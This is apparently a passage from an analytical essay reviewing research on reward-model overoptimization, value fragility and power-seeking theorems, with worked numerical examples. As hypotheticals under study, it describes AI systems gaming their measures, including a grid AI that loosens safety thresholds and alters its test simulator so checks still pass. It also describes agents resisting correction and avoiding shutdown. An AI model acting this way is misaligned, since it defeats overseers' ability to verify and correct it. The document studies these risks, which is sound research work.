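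In the second case, the goal averages 1 and can't go below 0, and large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. As the score m rises, the expected goal falls in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where b describes how quickly the error's tail thins out. If the smallest error is 1, the expected goal among scores above 10 is about 0.01 for b = 3 and about 0.001 for b = 4. A thinner tail makes the outcome worse in this example because a large error is then a surer sign of a low goal. So we can't predict how bad the outcome will be from the thickness of the tail alone.

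El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case of unlimited harm. The goal has no lower bound, and the measure's error has an average of zero and the same variance at every level of the goal. But the error's tail is slightly thicker for worse outcomes. As optimization increases, high scores therefore come more and more often from terrible outcomes, and the expected value of the goal goes to minus infinity. Checking only the error's average and variance at each level would not reveal the problem.

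| Goal | Error | Expected goal as the score rises | Result from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Independent bell curve | Rises without bound | Gao and colleagues |
| Between 0 and 1 | Independent, exponential | Rises, then levels off | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Between 0 and 1 | Independent power law | Rises, then returns to the starting average | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| At least 0, average 1 | Power law, largest where the goal is low | Falls to 0 | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
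| No floor | Power law, thickest where the goal is worst | Falls without bound | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |

Dependence of this kind could arise when an algorithm changes the people it serves. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommender whose user gradually comes to prefer whatever it shows them. The measure underestimates this effect, but its correlation with the goal is 0.8. Out of 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the best one scores 56,539 on the goal. The version that scores highest on the measure, with 61,099, scores only 986 on the goal. They acknowledge that this is a toy example, but the mistake in the measure is ordinary.

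### The curves of 2022

The best-known measurements of this effect in language models come from Gao and colleagues at OpenAI. Human ratings are expensive, so they replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked its score from the gold model.

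They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n responses and the one with the highest proxy score wins, which amounts to a KL divergence of log n − (n−1)/n. The other method was reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself. In both cases the gold score typically rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the fitted curves for the gold score R are

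- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d)

Here α describes the early gains and β describes the damage, and each method has its own values for both. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the second at d = e^(α/β − 1). Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so their peaks came later. Making the language model itself larger hardly moved the peak, though the researchers tried only two sizes.

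Results for single questions are less regular than the averages. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 responses by proxy score was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a confused description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, which had a higher gold score than the sponge.

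Both curves go to minus infinity as d grows, and Gao and colleagues write of an unbounded loss of utility in the limit, but they never observed anything like that. Their best-of-n data end at n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Suppose, with invented numbers, that α = 1 and β = 0.2. The gold score then peaks at 1.25, at about 6 nats, and is still 1.16 where the data end. It falls back to zero only at 25 nats, which would require choosing the best of about 200 billion responses.

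The gold score also can't fall without bound in their setup. Responses have a maximum length and a fixed vocabulary, so there are finitely many of them, and one has the lowest score. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, and Gao and colleagues say it probably doesn't hold there either.

Still, the researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to 10 nats. That is good evidence for a modest extrapolation. They advise caution about extrapolating further, because a more capable model might start to manipulate its reward model deliberately, and theirs were too weak to try.

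It is less clear why the gold score fell at all. With independent, bell-shaped errors, it would have kept rising. Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal failure, in which optimization produces responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. Kwa and colleagues likewise suspect that large errors tend to occur on bad responses. In their example, middling options have bell-shaped errors and excellent ones have none, so very high scores come almost entirely from middling options even though no error has a heavy tail. But they can't rule out the simpler possibility that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors and the open models didn't.

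### What later work changed

Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same rise and fall with these methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of human ones. The curve used for reinforcement learning fits the results well, but a quadratic in d fits about equally well. The two formulas fall at very different rates far beyond the data, so a good fit near the peak doesn't show how steep the later decline would be. The study also measured how often GPT-4 preferred the new responses, and that share can't go below zero.

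In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and studied how the peak depends on the amount of data. In their theory, the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a bell curve. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and the best of 2M draws is about √(2·log 2M) standard deviations above average. The data don't distinguish between the remaining responses, so choosing one of them gives an average reward in expectation. If every response is relevant to every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling on the true reward from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations above average.

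The measured peaks did grow roughly as the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57% for growth in proportion to M. Growth in proportion to log M explained 99.0%, so the experiment doesn't settle the exact form. Aouad and colleagues also derive that the KL budget, which limits how far to optimize, should grow in proportion to log M, so doubling it requires squaring the amount of data. Their experiments mainly tested the height of the peak, and best-of-n sampling stopped at 8,192 responses, or about 8 nats, so they give no more information about unlimited optimization than the 2022 data did.

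Developers can also collect new human feedback during training and update the reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that this slows the decline, but each update helps less than the last. Gao and colleagues derived a similar pattern from their curve, under simplifying assumptions. Splitting the same total distance d into k rounds adds β·d·log k to the final score, so going from one round to two helps about seven times as much as going from ten to eleven. The survey also says that the 2022 results prove Goodhart's law. That claim is too strong, because the law has many versions, and in some of them the goal never stops rising.

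### The argument for a cap

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) concludes from the theorems that developers of general-purpose AI need a "principled limit" on optimization.

1. Training never fully achieves its objective, because data, computing power and the size of the model are all finite.
2. The objective never fully captures what the developers want.
3. There is therefore always an error. Nobody can write the true goal down as a formula, so nobody can know the error's tail.
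4. Avoiding the strong form of Goodhart's law requires the error to have a thinner tail than the goal. That is unlikely, since the error can grow along every dimension that the objective leaves out.
5. Nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and capable agents may resist correction once they pass it. Developers should therefore stop training early or limit the size of the model.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, but they establish only that the error isn't zero. The error isn't zero in the bell-curve case either, and the goal still improves forever. The first step also counts stopping early among the reasons training falls short of its objective, which is odd because the last step recommends stopping early. Falling short of an objective can be good if the objective is flawed.

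The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth step. Not knowing the tail is no evidence that it is heavy. Neglected dimensions and feedback loops like the recommender's are better reasons to expect a heavy tail. But Maier and colleagues don't measure a tail, and the few measurements by Kwa and colleagues suggest that tails are light for reward models, though not necessarily for the error itself. Calling the strong form a "plausible default" seems fair as a warning but is too strong as a forecast.

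The fifth step treats writing the goal down and recognizing it as the same thing. People can rate an AI system's outputs without having a formula for what they value, so developers can optimize a little, collect new ratings, and stop when the ratings fall. This fails if the first bad outcome is irreversible or the system learns to fool the raters, which are the cases Maier and colleagues care about most. Their argument for a cap is much stronger in those cases than for an ordinary chatbot whose answers get worse.

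Even then, a cap only helps if it is below the breaking point, and someone who can't locate that point can't be sure where to set the cap. Maier and colleagues don't suggest a number. The budget rule of Aouad and colleagues comes closer to providing one, but it applies to a reward model trained on a known number of comparisons and doesn't cover an agent that might resist correction.

### The tail within reach

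Capping the error changes the result in the limit but makes no practical difference to the employer with Cauchy errors. If no error can exceed 20, average ability at a score of 10 is still 0.20. An applicant who scores 25 must have an ability of at least 5, because luck can account for only 20 points. As scores increase further, this minimum ability rises without bound, so the cap turns failure into unlimited success. But only about one applicant in 20 billion would score 25.

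Whether a flawed measure fails under heavy optimization depends on the tail of its error over the range of scores the optimizer can reach, including whether the large errors there go with bad outcomes. Best-of-n sampling mostly picks from the top 1/n of scores, so a developer who plans to use the best of 1,000 responses needs to know about the errors in roughly the top 0.1%. The developer can learn about them by having people rate responses from that group. The average error over all responses and the correlation between measure and goal are both poor guides to these errors.

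This check gets harder as optimization gets stronger. Reaching 10 nats by best-of-n takes about 60,000 responses to each prompt, while reaching 20 takes about 1.3 billion. Reinforcement learning can move a model that far without anyone having sampled such responses from the original model. The developer can rate the trained model's responses after training, or search for high-scoring responses beforehand, as Kwa and colleagues did. Finding a high-scoring response that people hate shows that the measure has a dangerous error an optimizer could reach, but if the search finds none, a stronger optimizer still might.

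## Does a small error in a goal become a catastrophe at the limit?

The errors in the previous section were mostly measurement noise, but a goal can also be wrong because whoever specified it forgot something people care about or got one case badly wrong. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that such a mistake could be catastrophic, because the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system that inherits human morality in reliable detail.

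Yudkowsky imagines three minds that each have almost all human values. The first lacks boredom, and spends the rest of time replaying a single perfect experience. The second wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it has the feeling of helping a friend without helping anybody. The third values everything except conscious experience, and makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy, though Yudkowsky isn't sure such a mind is possible. He thinks more than one omission would be this bad, but not every one.

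The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the claim in *An even deeper atheism*. He takes the broader lesson to be that extreme optimization of a slightly wrong utility function tends to produce a worthless outcome. The closest thing to a formal argument he has seen for this is extremal Goodhart, from the previous section. If the wrong function matches the right one only on the options people normally consider, its top-scoring option overall is probably no better than a random arrangement of matter.

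Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument airtight, since it leaves open when and why the agreement breaks down. It may also prove too much. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetition or with life in an experience machine, so by Yudkowsky's standard their ideal futures are worthless. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, agree about most everyday choices with negative utilitarians, who care only about suffering. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would empty it. Taken far enough, the argument implies that none of us should trust anyone else with the future, or even trust ourselves after a book has slightly changed our values. Carlsmith rejects that conclusion and expects that plenty of people would do far better than a machine that only makes paperclips.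 If differences between people turn out to be harmless, he suggests, we might learn something from that about differences between people and AIs.

### What counts as a small error?

Small changes to a goal usually have small effects. Suppose a thermostat's true goal is to minimize the squared difference between the room's temperature and 20°C, and somebody sets the target to 20.1°C by mistake. A perfect optimizer makes the room a tenth of a degree too warm, and extra power doesn't make the error worse. But *Formalizing the fragility of values* points out that putting a minus sign in front of a utility function changes about one bit and gives the worst possible result.

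We can also prove a general bound on the loss. Suppose the value the agent assigns to each state of the world differs from ours by at most ε. The agent can then overrate its favourite state by at most ε and underrate our favourite by at most ε, so its favourite is at most 2ε worse for us than our own. If values range from 0 to 1 and the error is at most 0.01 in every state, we lose at most 0.02, even with unlimited optimization.

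A catastrophe therefore requires a large error somewhere. The trouble is that a goal can be right about almost everything and still contain one.

### Leaving something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a goal that leaves out some of what people care about. People want more of each of several attributes of the world, but a shared resource limit forces trade-offs between them. A robot is given a proxy goal that depends on only some of these attributes. Each attribute has a lowest possible value.

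Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its proxy is at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score.

They illustrate the model with a recommender system that has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content, and the community's well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose those two start at 1, the other two start at 7, and nothing can go below zero. True utility starts at 16. As the system shifts resources toward revenue and engagement, true utility rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, and then falls to 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero. The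 system ends up somewhat worse than if it had not optimized at all, but the loss is hardly catastrophic.

Their second theorem shows when the result is a catastrophe. However low a level of utility we name, optimizing any such incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility below it, as long as an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds if and only if changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This condition is met if, for example, people care less and less about an attribute, relative to the resources it uses, as they get more of it.

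This invented example shows how much depends on that. Income a and clean air b share a resource limit, a + b ≤ 10. Both start at 5, and the robot's proxy counts only income. In one version, a unit of income is always worth two units of clean air. In the other, each extra unit of either is worth half as much as the one before, and utility is scaled so that zero would be perfect.

| Floor for clean air | Final income | Utility 2a + b | Utility −2^(−a) − 2^(−b) |
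|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (no change) | 5 | 15 | −0.06 |
| 0 | 10 | 20 | −1 |
| −10 | 20 | 30 | −1,024 |
| −20 | 30 | 40 | −1,048,576 |

In the first version, leaving clean air out of the goal never does any harm, because the income is always worth more than the air it replaces. In the second, the damage roughly doubles each time the floor drops by one, so the size of the catastrophe depends on where the modeller puts the floor. Diminishing returns are realistic for most things people value, but anyone who predicts a disaster from this theorem needs to say how low the omitted attribute can go in reality.

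This model already has the kind of resource limit that a factory planner would add to repair an unbounded model, and here the limit causes the harm. If resources were unlimited, the robot could raise income without reducing clean air. The theorem also assumes that the robot always prefers more of whatever its proxy counts. A robot that gained nothing from income above 12 would have no reason to push clean air below −2, and utility would fall only to about −4.

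Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study two remedies. If the robot can hold every omitted attribute constant, a suitable proxy matches true utility exactly, though it is hard to make a robot preserve things nobody has listed. The other remedy is for people to keep replacing the proxy with one that counts the attributes they currently care about most. This guarantees improvement for a while if the robot doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world faster than people can react. If the robot can waste resources, it might destroy a great deal of one attribute for a tiny gain in another, and the safest policy in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. Combining the two remedies converges to the best possible state.

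### Getting the trade-offs wrong

According to Cross and colleagues, Neth (2026) finds this model insightful but objects that it considers too few kinds of proxy. Someone might give an agent a goal that includes every attribute but is simpler than what people want. Such a goal seems as natural as one that omits an attribute, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

A small error in a goal can become a catastrophe in one of the three models that Cross and colleagues study. The agent in that model cares about all the right attributes but may trade them off at the wrong rates. It therefore always ends up on the frontier, where raising one attribute means lowering another. They prove that if the possible combinations of attributes are bounded, some goal of this kind leads to the worst point on the frontier. For example, a restaurant's AI might care about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction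 but still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

The worst point on the frontier may not be very bad. It is the worst state of all only if the set of possible combinations has an unusual shape, which Cross and colleagues call "not terribly natural". The size of the error also matters. In the recommender example, small errors in the trade-offs are nearly harmless, even at the limit. Suppose the agent counts all four attributes but gives revenue too much weight. If the weight is 10% too high, an unlimited optimizer reaches a true utility of 19.98 out of a possible 20. If the weight is twice what it should be, the true utility is 18.9, and if it is ten times what it should be, 12.8.

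### One wrong entry

In the other two models, the agent can be badly wrong about a small share of states. Cross and colleagues call a goal catastrophic if unlimited optimization drives expected human value to its minimum, regardless of which optimizer the agent uses or what the starting probabilities are.

In their railway example, an AI controls two switches at a junction where two trains are arriving. People want both trains to go straight. Turning slows a train, and if both trains turn, they crash.

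| Setting | Value to people | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The AI agrees with people about three of the four settings and still prefers the crash. In a finite world where people consider no state perfect, there is always a catastrophic goal that differs from theirs only in its rating of a single state. A junction with 20 switches has 1,048,576 settings, so even a test that guarantees agreement on 99.9999% of them still allows one wrong rating.

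If people do rate some states as a perfect 1, the AI has to be wrong about all of those and at least one more. Otherwise it could be indifferent between a perfect state and the crash, and some optimizers would choose the perfect state. (This version of the theorem assumes that people assign at least three different values.)

Their third result concerns a continuous world, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. The developers sample states at random and make sure that the AI's values rarely differ from human values by more than some tolerance. However strict the test, a catastrophic goal can pass it. The proof builds one:

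1. Start with human values, and trim the highest and lowest slightly so that nothing reaches 0 or 1.
2. At the state people consider worst, add a narrow spike that rises to 1.
3. Somewhere else, add a narrow dip to 0, because the model requires values to cover the whole range.
4. Make the spike and the dip so narrow that the test almost never lands on them.

Unlimited optimization then puts all the probability on the tip of the spike. The developers could rule out this exact goal by always checking the worst state, but goals almost as bad would still pass.

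Cross and colleagues caution that proving that such goals exist doesn't show that they're likely. They admit that the spiked goal isn't particularly natural, and they expect the most natural goals that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Machine learning seems to favour simple functions, so they consider estimating the probability of a catastrophic goal by giving simpler goals more weight. But simplicity depends on the language used to describe the goals, and by choosing the language, we can make that probability as high or as low as we like. An estimate would require knowing which measure of simplicity fits real training.

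### Finding the spike

Even if an agent has a spike in its values, it still needs to find it. The following illustration uses invented numbers and the Boltzmann optimizer from earlier. Suppose the spike covers a share w of all states, weighted by their starting probability, and has a flat top. The agent's values are higher there by D than everywhere else, where they are constant. The spike's total weight is then w·e^(kD), against 1 − w for everything else, so for small w it holds half the probability when

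k = ln(1/w) / D.

If the spike covers one state in a trillion and D = 0.1, k is about 276. The table assumes that people value the spike at 0 and everything else at 0.9.

| k | Probability of the spike | Expected human value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000000001% | 0.90 |
| 200 | 0.05% | 0.90 |
| 250 | 6.7% | 0.84 |
| 276 | 49% | 0.46 |
| 300 | 91% | 0.08 |

Expected human value barely changes as k rises from 0 to 200, then quickly collapses. Making the spike a trillion times rarer only doubles the k required for the collapse, to about 553.

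An agent that samples states at random and keeps the best one would need about a trillion tries to hit the original spike, and a trillion times as many to hit the rarer one. Hill climbing wouldn't help either, since the score is the same everywhere outside the spike. The Boltzmann formula leaves out this difficulty because it adjusts the probability of every state according to its score, as if the scores were already known. But an agent that can work out from its own values where they peak could go straight there.

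So whether this limit matters depends on how the optimizer searches. A blind optimizer is about as likely to miss the spike as developers who rely on random testing, which is also a blind search. The dangerous case is an agent that understands its own values better than its testers do.

### Mistaking a means for an end

A small error in a goal can do damage even in a tiny world, where the agent has almost nothing to search. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states, which we can picture as a treasure-hunting robot's work. Waiting for a new site earns nothing, a day of digging loses 1, and a day of collecting the treasure earns 100. After collecting, the robot waits an average of 100 days for the next site. If it works as intended, each cycle averages 102 days and earns 99, or about 0.97 a day.

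Now suppose the robot learns its goal from people's choices. People choose to dig because they expect treasure, but the robot concludes that digging is worth +1 in itself. Under this goal, the intended plan earns 101 every 102 days, slightly less than the 1 a day from digging forever. The robot therefore digs forever and never collects the treasure, so its true average is −1 a day, the worst possible result.

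The error is only 2 points on a scale that goes up to 100. The earlier 2ε guarantee still holds, but it allows a loss of up to 4 points a day, which isn't reassuring when the best plan earns less than 1. An error has to be small compared with the differences between the plans an agent can carry out, and comparing it with the largest reward can be misleading.

Marklund and his coauthors prove that a standard way of learning rewards from human choices can make this mistake. If people judge each step partly by what they expect to follow, but the method assumes they judge only the step itself, the method learns a state's long-term value instead of its immediate reward. The researchers find that this is especially harmful when the agent can't visit the rewarding states often and can linger in an unrewarding state that normally leads to them. They expect the problem to arise more widely, but have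 proved the severe outcome only for the three-state example.

### How much would the designer have to specify?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, the same researchers (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) derive a more general result for very capable agents. They study consequentialist objectives, which score the outcome and not the actions that led to it.

They define a catastrophe by comparing two robots. A humanoid robot with a random, untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a randomly chosen goal could rearrange the world into something worthless. A catastrophe is any outcome worse than some threshold between these two. In this model, the danger therefore comes from competence, not from random behaviour.

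To keep such an agent above the threshold, the designer has to put at least this many bits of information about the true goal into the agent's objective:

(1/p) · D(t‖v).

Here t is the threshold, and v is slightly above the average result of pursuing a random goal. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities t and v. For each outcome, we take the highest probability with which the agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and p is the largest of these averages. If p is small, the designer needs a long list of acceptable outcomes, because most of them will turn out to be impossible.

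The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent knows its environment fully and finds the best possible policy for its objective.
- The designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about the environment.
- The values of different outcomes are independent, so that learning about one says nothing about another.
- Which outcomes are possible is unrelated to which ones are good.

Suppose t = 0.5 and v = 0.001, so the divergence is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the designer needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is a lot but not obviously out of reach.

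Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement is far larger. They suggest that specifying one outcome for an AI that maintains a company's software might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. But by their own analysis, the divergence depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on the length of a full description of one. Each outcome would require a terabyte only if safe outcomes were rarer than one in 2 to the power of several trillion. That is possible if nearly every arrangement of the world is worthless, as Yudkowsky believes, but the theorem assumes this rarity rather than proving it.

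Independence is an even stronger assumption. Someone who learns that a blackout on Monday is bad can infer that a blackout on Tuesday is bad too. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into groups and everything in a group has the same value. They argue that p could remain tiny because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. This seems doubtful for broad groups, because a capable agent can almost always find some way to keep the power on, even if it can't bring about one exact sequence of events.

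Still, they describe a plausible way for things to go wrong. For example, an AI that runs the software for an electricity grid might be scored on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Many outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI could reduce outages by loosening the safety thresholds, then alter the simulator so the tests still pass. Its score would improve while the risk of a huge blackout grew. Designers could forbid this trick once they knew about it, but they can't list every trick in advance.

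The theorem concerns an agent at the limit of capability. For weaker agents, Marklund and colleagues prove a more hopeful result called Goldilocks' Law. They take the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment, and penalize the agent for moving away from them. If some of these policies are in fact better than others, even a tiny amount of information about the true goal guarantees that some objective, optimized by some positive amount, does better on average than any of them. The result doesn't provide a method for finding that objective or deciding how far to optimize it, and the improvement could be very small.

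They write that their results apply to any objective that modern AI development pipelines produce, which is too strong a claim given the assumption of independence. They also acknowledge that developers often deploy systems with fixed parameters, which don't explicitly optimize such an objective once in use. They leave for later work the question of whether those systems behave as if they were optimizing one.

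### Goals that tolerate errors

In a later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith accepts a version of fragility for the sake of argument. He grants that if an AI optimizes extremely hard for long-term goals about the state of the world, and those goals aren't exactly right, the result is roughly worthless. But he denies that we need to build such an AI. He would rather build systems that follow instructions and reject dangerous options because of what those options are, regardless of their expected long-term results.

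He thinks such systems can tolerate more error. An image classifier may recognize cats in a strange way, and fail on pictures that no human would misjudge, yet still be reliable in practice. Similarly, suppose an AI has learned a concept close to honesty, which he calls "schmonesty", that leads to the same behaviour as honesty in training but differs in some other cases. An agent that searches the whole world for its favourite state will seek out any terrible state that a flaw in its values makes attractive. If an AI instead uses schmonesty to reject options, the flaw matters only if the AI actually faces a dangerous situation where the two concepts differ, and the difference leads it to do something catastrophic.

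Carlsmith doesn't think this settles the matter. An AI that also has some long-term goals might find a harmful plan that technically breaks none of its rules, or decide that the stakes justify breaking one. Giving the rules absolute priority could make it obsessed with avoiding the slightest chance of breaking them. The stranger its motives are, the harder it is to predict how they will apply in a new situation. Carlsmith is more optimistic than Yudkowsky about relying on such motives in AIs smarter than people, but he still calls doing so extremely dangerous.

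## Does the argument for power-seeking depend on perfect agents?

An agent with a harmless goal can still be dangerous because of what it does to achieve that goal. Omohundro argued in 2008 that an advanced AI system would probably try to survive, keep its goals from changing, improve itself and acquire resources, whatever its final goal. In 2012, Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents will probably pursue such things because they raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals.

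Bostrom also holds that intelligence doesn't determine goals, so a highly intelligent machine might want only to calculate digits of π. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes Bostrom's view that even this machine would often have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate potential threats. People might be threats, and their bodies contain matter the machine could use.

Some critics object that humans seek power because of how they evolved, and that machines have no such past. Carlsmith replies in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that the argument is based on the usefulness of power for pursuing objectives, not on an analogy with humans. He thinks a stronger version of the objection is that training a system not to seek power might not be very hard if developers try, whereas human evolution involved no such effort.

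Nothing in this informal argument requires a perfect agent, but the best-known attempt to prove it does.

### A theorem about optimal policies

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Alexander Turner and four colleagues model the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states, the actions available in them, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy specifies the agent's action in each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by a discount factor γ, so an agent with γ close to 1 is patient and cares mostly about its long-run average reward.

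They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V(s) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward for being in s, V(s) is the most discounted reward the agent can collect from there, and E is the average over a range of reward functions. The fraction turns the total into a reward per step. Suppose we draw each state's reward at random between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down for good stays in a single state, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can choose between two permanent states has a power of 2/3, which is the average of the larger of two random numbers. With three to choose from, its power is 3/4.

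The main argument relies on symmetry. If a reward function makes shutdown the best place to end up, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for another state where the agent could remain makes that other state best. Each reward function that favours shutdown therefore has a partner that favours staying on, so at least half of the ways to rearrange the rewards favour staying on. Turner and colleagues prove this for agents that maximize their long-run average reward. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions would lead such an agent to avoid the ghosts, because a dead Pac-Man stays in one state forever while a live one can still reach thousands of others.

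Having more power isn't always the better choice. Suppose one path leads directly to a junction with two final states, while a longer path leads to a junction with those two and one extra. The second junction has more power (3/4 against 2/3). But the direct path reaches the two shared states sooner, so with random rewards the longer path is optimal only a third of the time, when the extra state is the best one.

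### Four ways to end the day

Suppose a warehouse robot can end the day in one of four ways: shut down, charging, patrolling or sorting parcels. The rewards for these outcomes are 3, 2, 1 and 0, in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in six of the 24 possible orders, so if every order is equally likely, an optimal robot avoids shutdown with a probability of three quarters.

If a Boltzmann optimizer replaces the perfect robot, its chance of avoiding shutdown depends on its optimizing power k and the reward for shutdown, as the table shows. The optimizer starts with equal weight on the four outcomes, except in the last column, where shutdown starts with a probability of 97% and the other outcomes with 1% each.

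| k | Shutdown worth 3 | Worth 2 | Worth 1 | Worth 0 | Average | Average if shutdown starts at 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 3% |
| 1 | 35.6% | 76.3% | 91.3% | 96.8% | 75% | 9% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 99.3% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 75% | 65% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 75% | 75% |

With equal starting weights, the robot's average chance of avoiding shutdown is 75% at every level of optimizing power. Across the 24 orders, each outcome gets each reward equally often, so each of the four has an average probability of a quarter. The 75% therefore comes from the assumed spread of goals and from having three alternatives to shutdown, not from perfect choice. A robot with k = 0 also avoids shutdown 75% of the time, but only because it picks an outcome at random, which nobody would call power-seeking.

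Optimizing power does change how individual robots behave. At k = 0 every robot has a 75% chance of avoiding shutdown, while at k = 10 about three quarters of them almost always avoid it and the rest almost never do.

The last column is probably closer to what people worry about. A robot usually shuts down because somebody presses a button, so shutdown happens unless the robot prevents it. In that case, more optimizing power raises the average chance of avoiding shutdown from 3% to 75%. But the robot still doesn't have to be perfect, since most of that increase occurs by k = 5.

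### Agents that are easy to redirect

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality and considers instead how easily a change of goal redirects a decision-maker. Suppose that for every goal that leads the decision-maker to choose shutdown, n different rearrangements of that goal lead it to choose something else. If these rearrangements don't overlap, then at least n/(n + 1) of all rearrangements make the alternatives at least as likely as shutdown. The warehouse robot has n = 3, which gives three quarters again.

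The argument covers agents that choose at random among the options that are good enough, and agents that sample a few options and take the best. It even covers an agent that seeks the lowest reward, because shutdown has the lowest reward in only a quarter of the orders. But it doesn't cover a machine that shuts down regardless of its goal.

A weak learner can be hard to redirect too. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari adventure game, the player collects treasure in a temple full of traps. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never gets out of the first room, so a reward for treasure elsewhere doesn't make it leave. Suppose a better algorithm can reach both a key in the first room and a sword beyond it. If it stays in the room because keys are worth more than swords, swapping the two rewards makes it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be easier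 to redirect, since a useful training method has to work for many tasks.

That seems plausible, and it makes the argument relevant to systems that are far from perfect. But developers who can easily redirect a system may be able to redirect it toward accepting shutdown. The theorem counts possible goals but doesn't predict which ones developers will choose.

The result also depends on what we assign rewards to. Suppose the player in *Montezuma's Revenge* will die unless it starts by climbing down a ladder, which is one of five possible first moves. If we rearrange rewards for the first move, at least four fifths of the rearrangements favour one of the other moves, and the player dies. If we rearrange rewards for what is on the screen much later, most rearrangements favour staying alive. Turner and Tadepalli consider systems less worrying, but also less useful, if they are easy to redirect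 only at the level of single actions.

### Goals that survive training

Developers don't pick goals at random, and an agent may not adopt its reward function as its goal, as Turner himself argued in 2022. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) therefore considers only goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training. Several goals can fit the same behaviour. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

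Krakovna and Kramar assume the agent learns a random goal from those consistent with its training. They then put it in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on.

1. The agent never visited the states it can now reach during training, so we can rearrange their rewards and the goal will still fit.
2. Suppose shutdown is the best option under some goal. Swap its reward with that of a state the agent can keep returning to.
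3. The agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, but it can collect the other reward again and again. After the swap, shutdown is no longer best.
4. If there are n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the fitting goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With 99 states, that is 99%.

The agent also has to be patient enough. For example, if a state takes ten more steps to reach than shutdown does, and the agent can then stay there, a discount factor above about 0.84 is sufficient.

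Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions, and some are very restrictive. Their theorem assumes the agent is never shut down during training, so it doesn't apply if developers regularly shut the agent down and reward it for cooperating. Such training might not carry over to a very different situation, but experiments would have to test that. The theorem also assumes that rewards are never negative. If every state had a negative reward, a patient agent would usually prefer to shut down, because it would then receive that reward only once.

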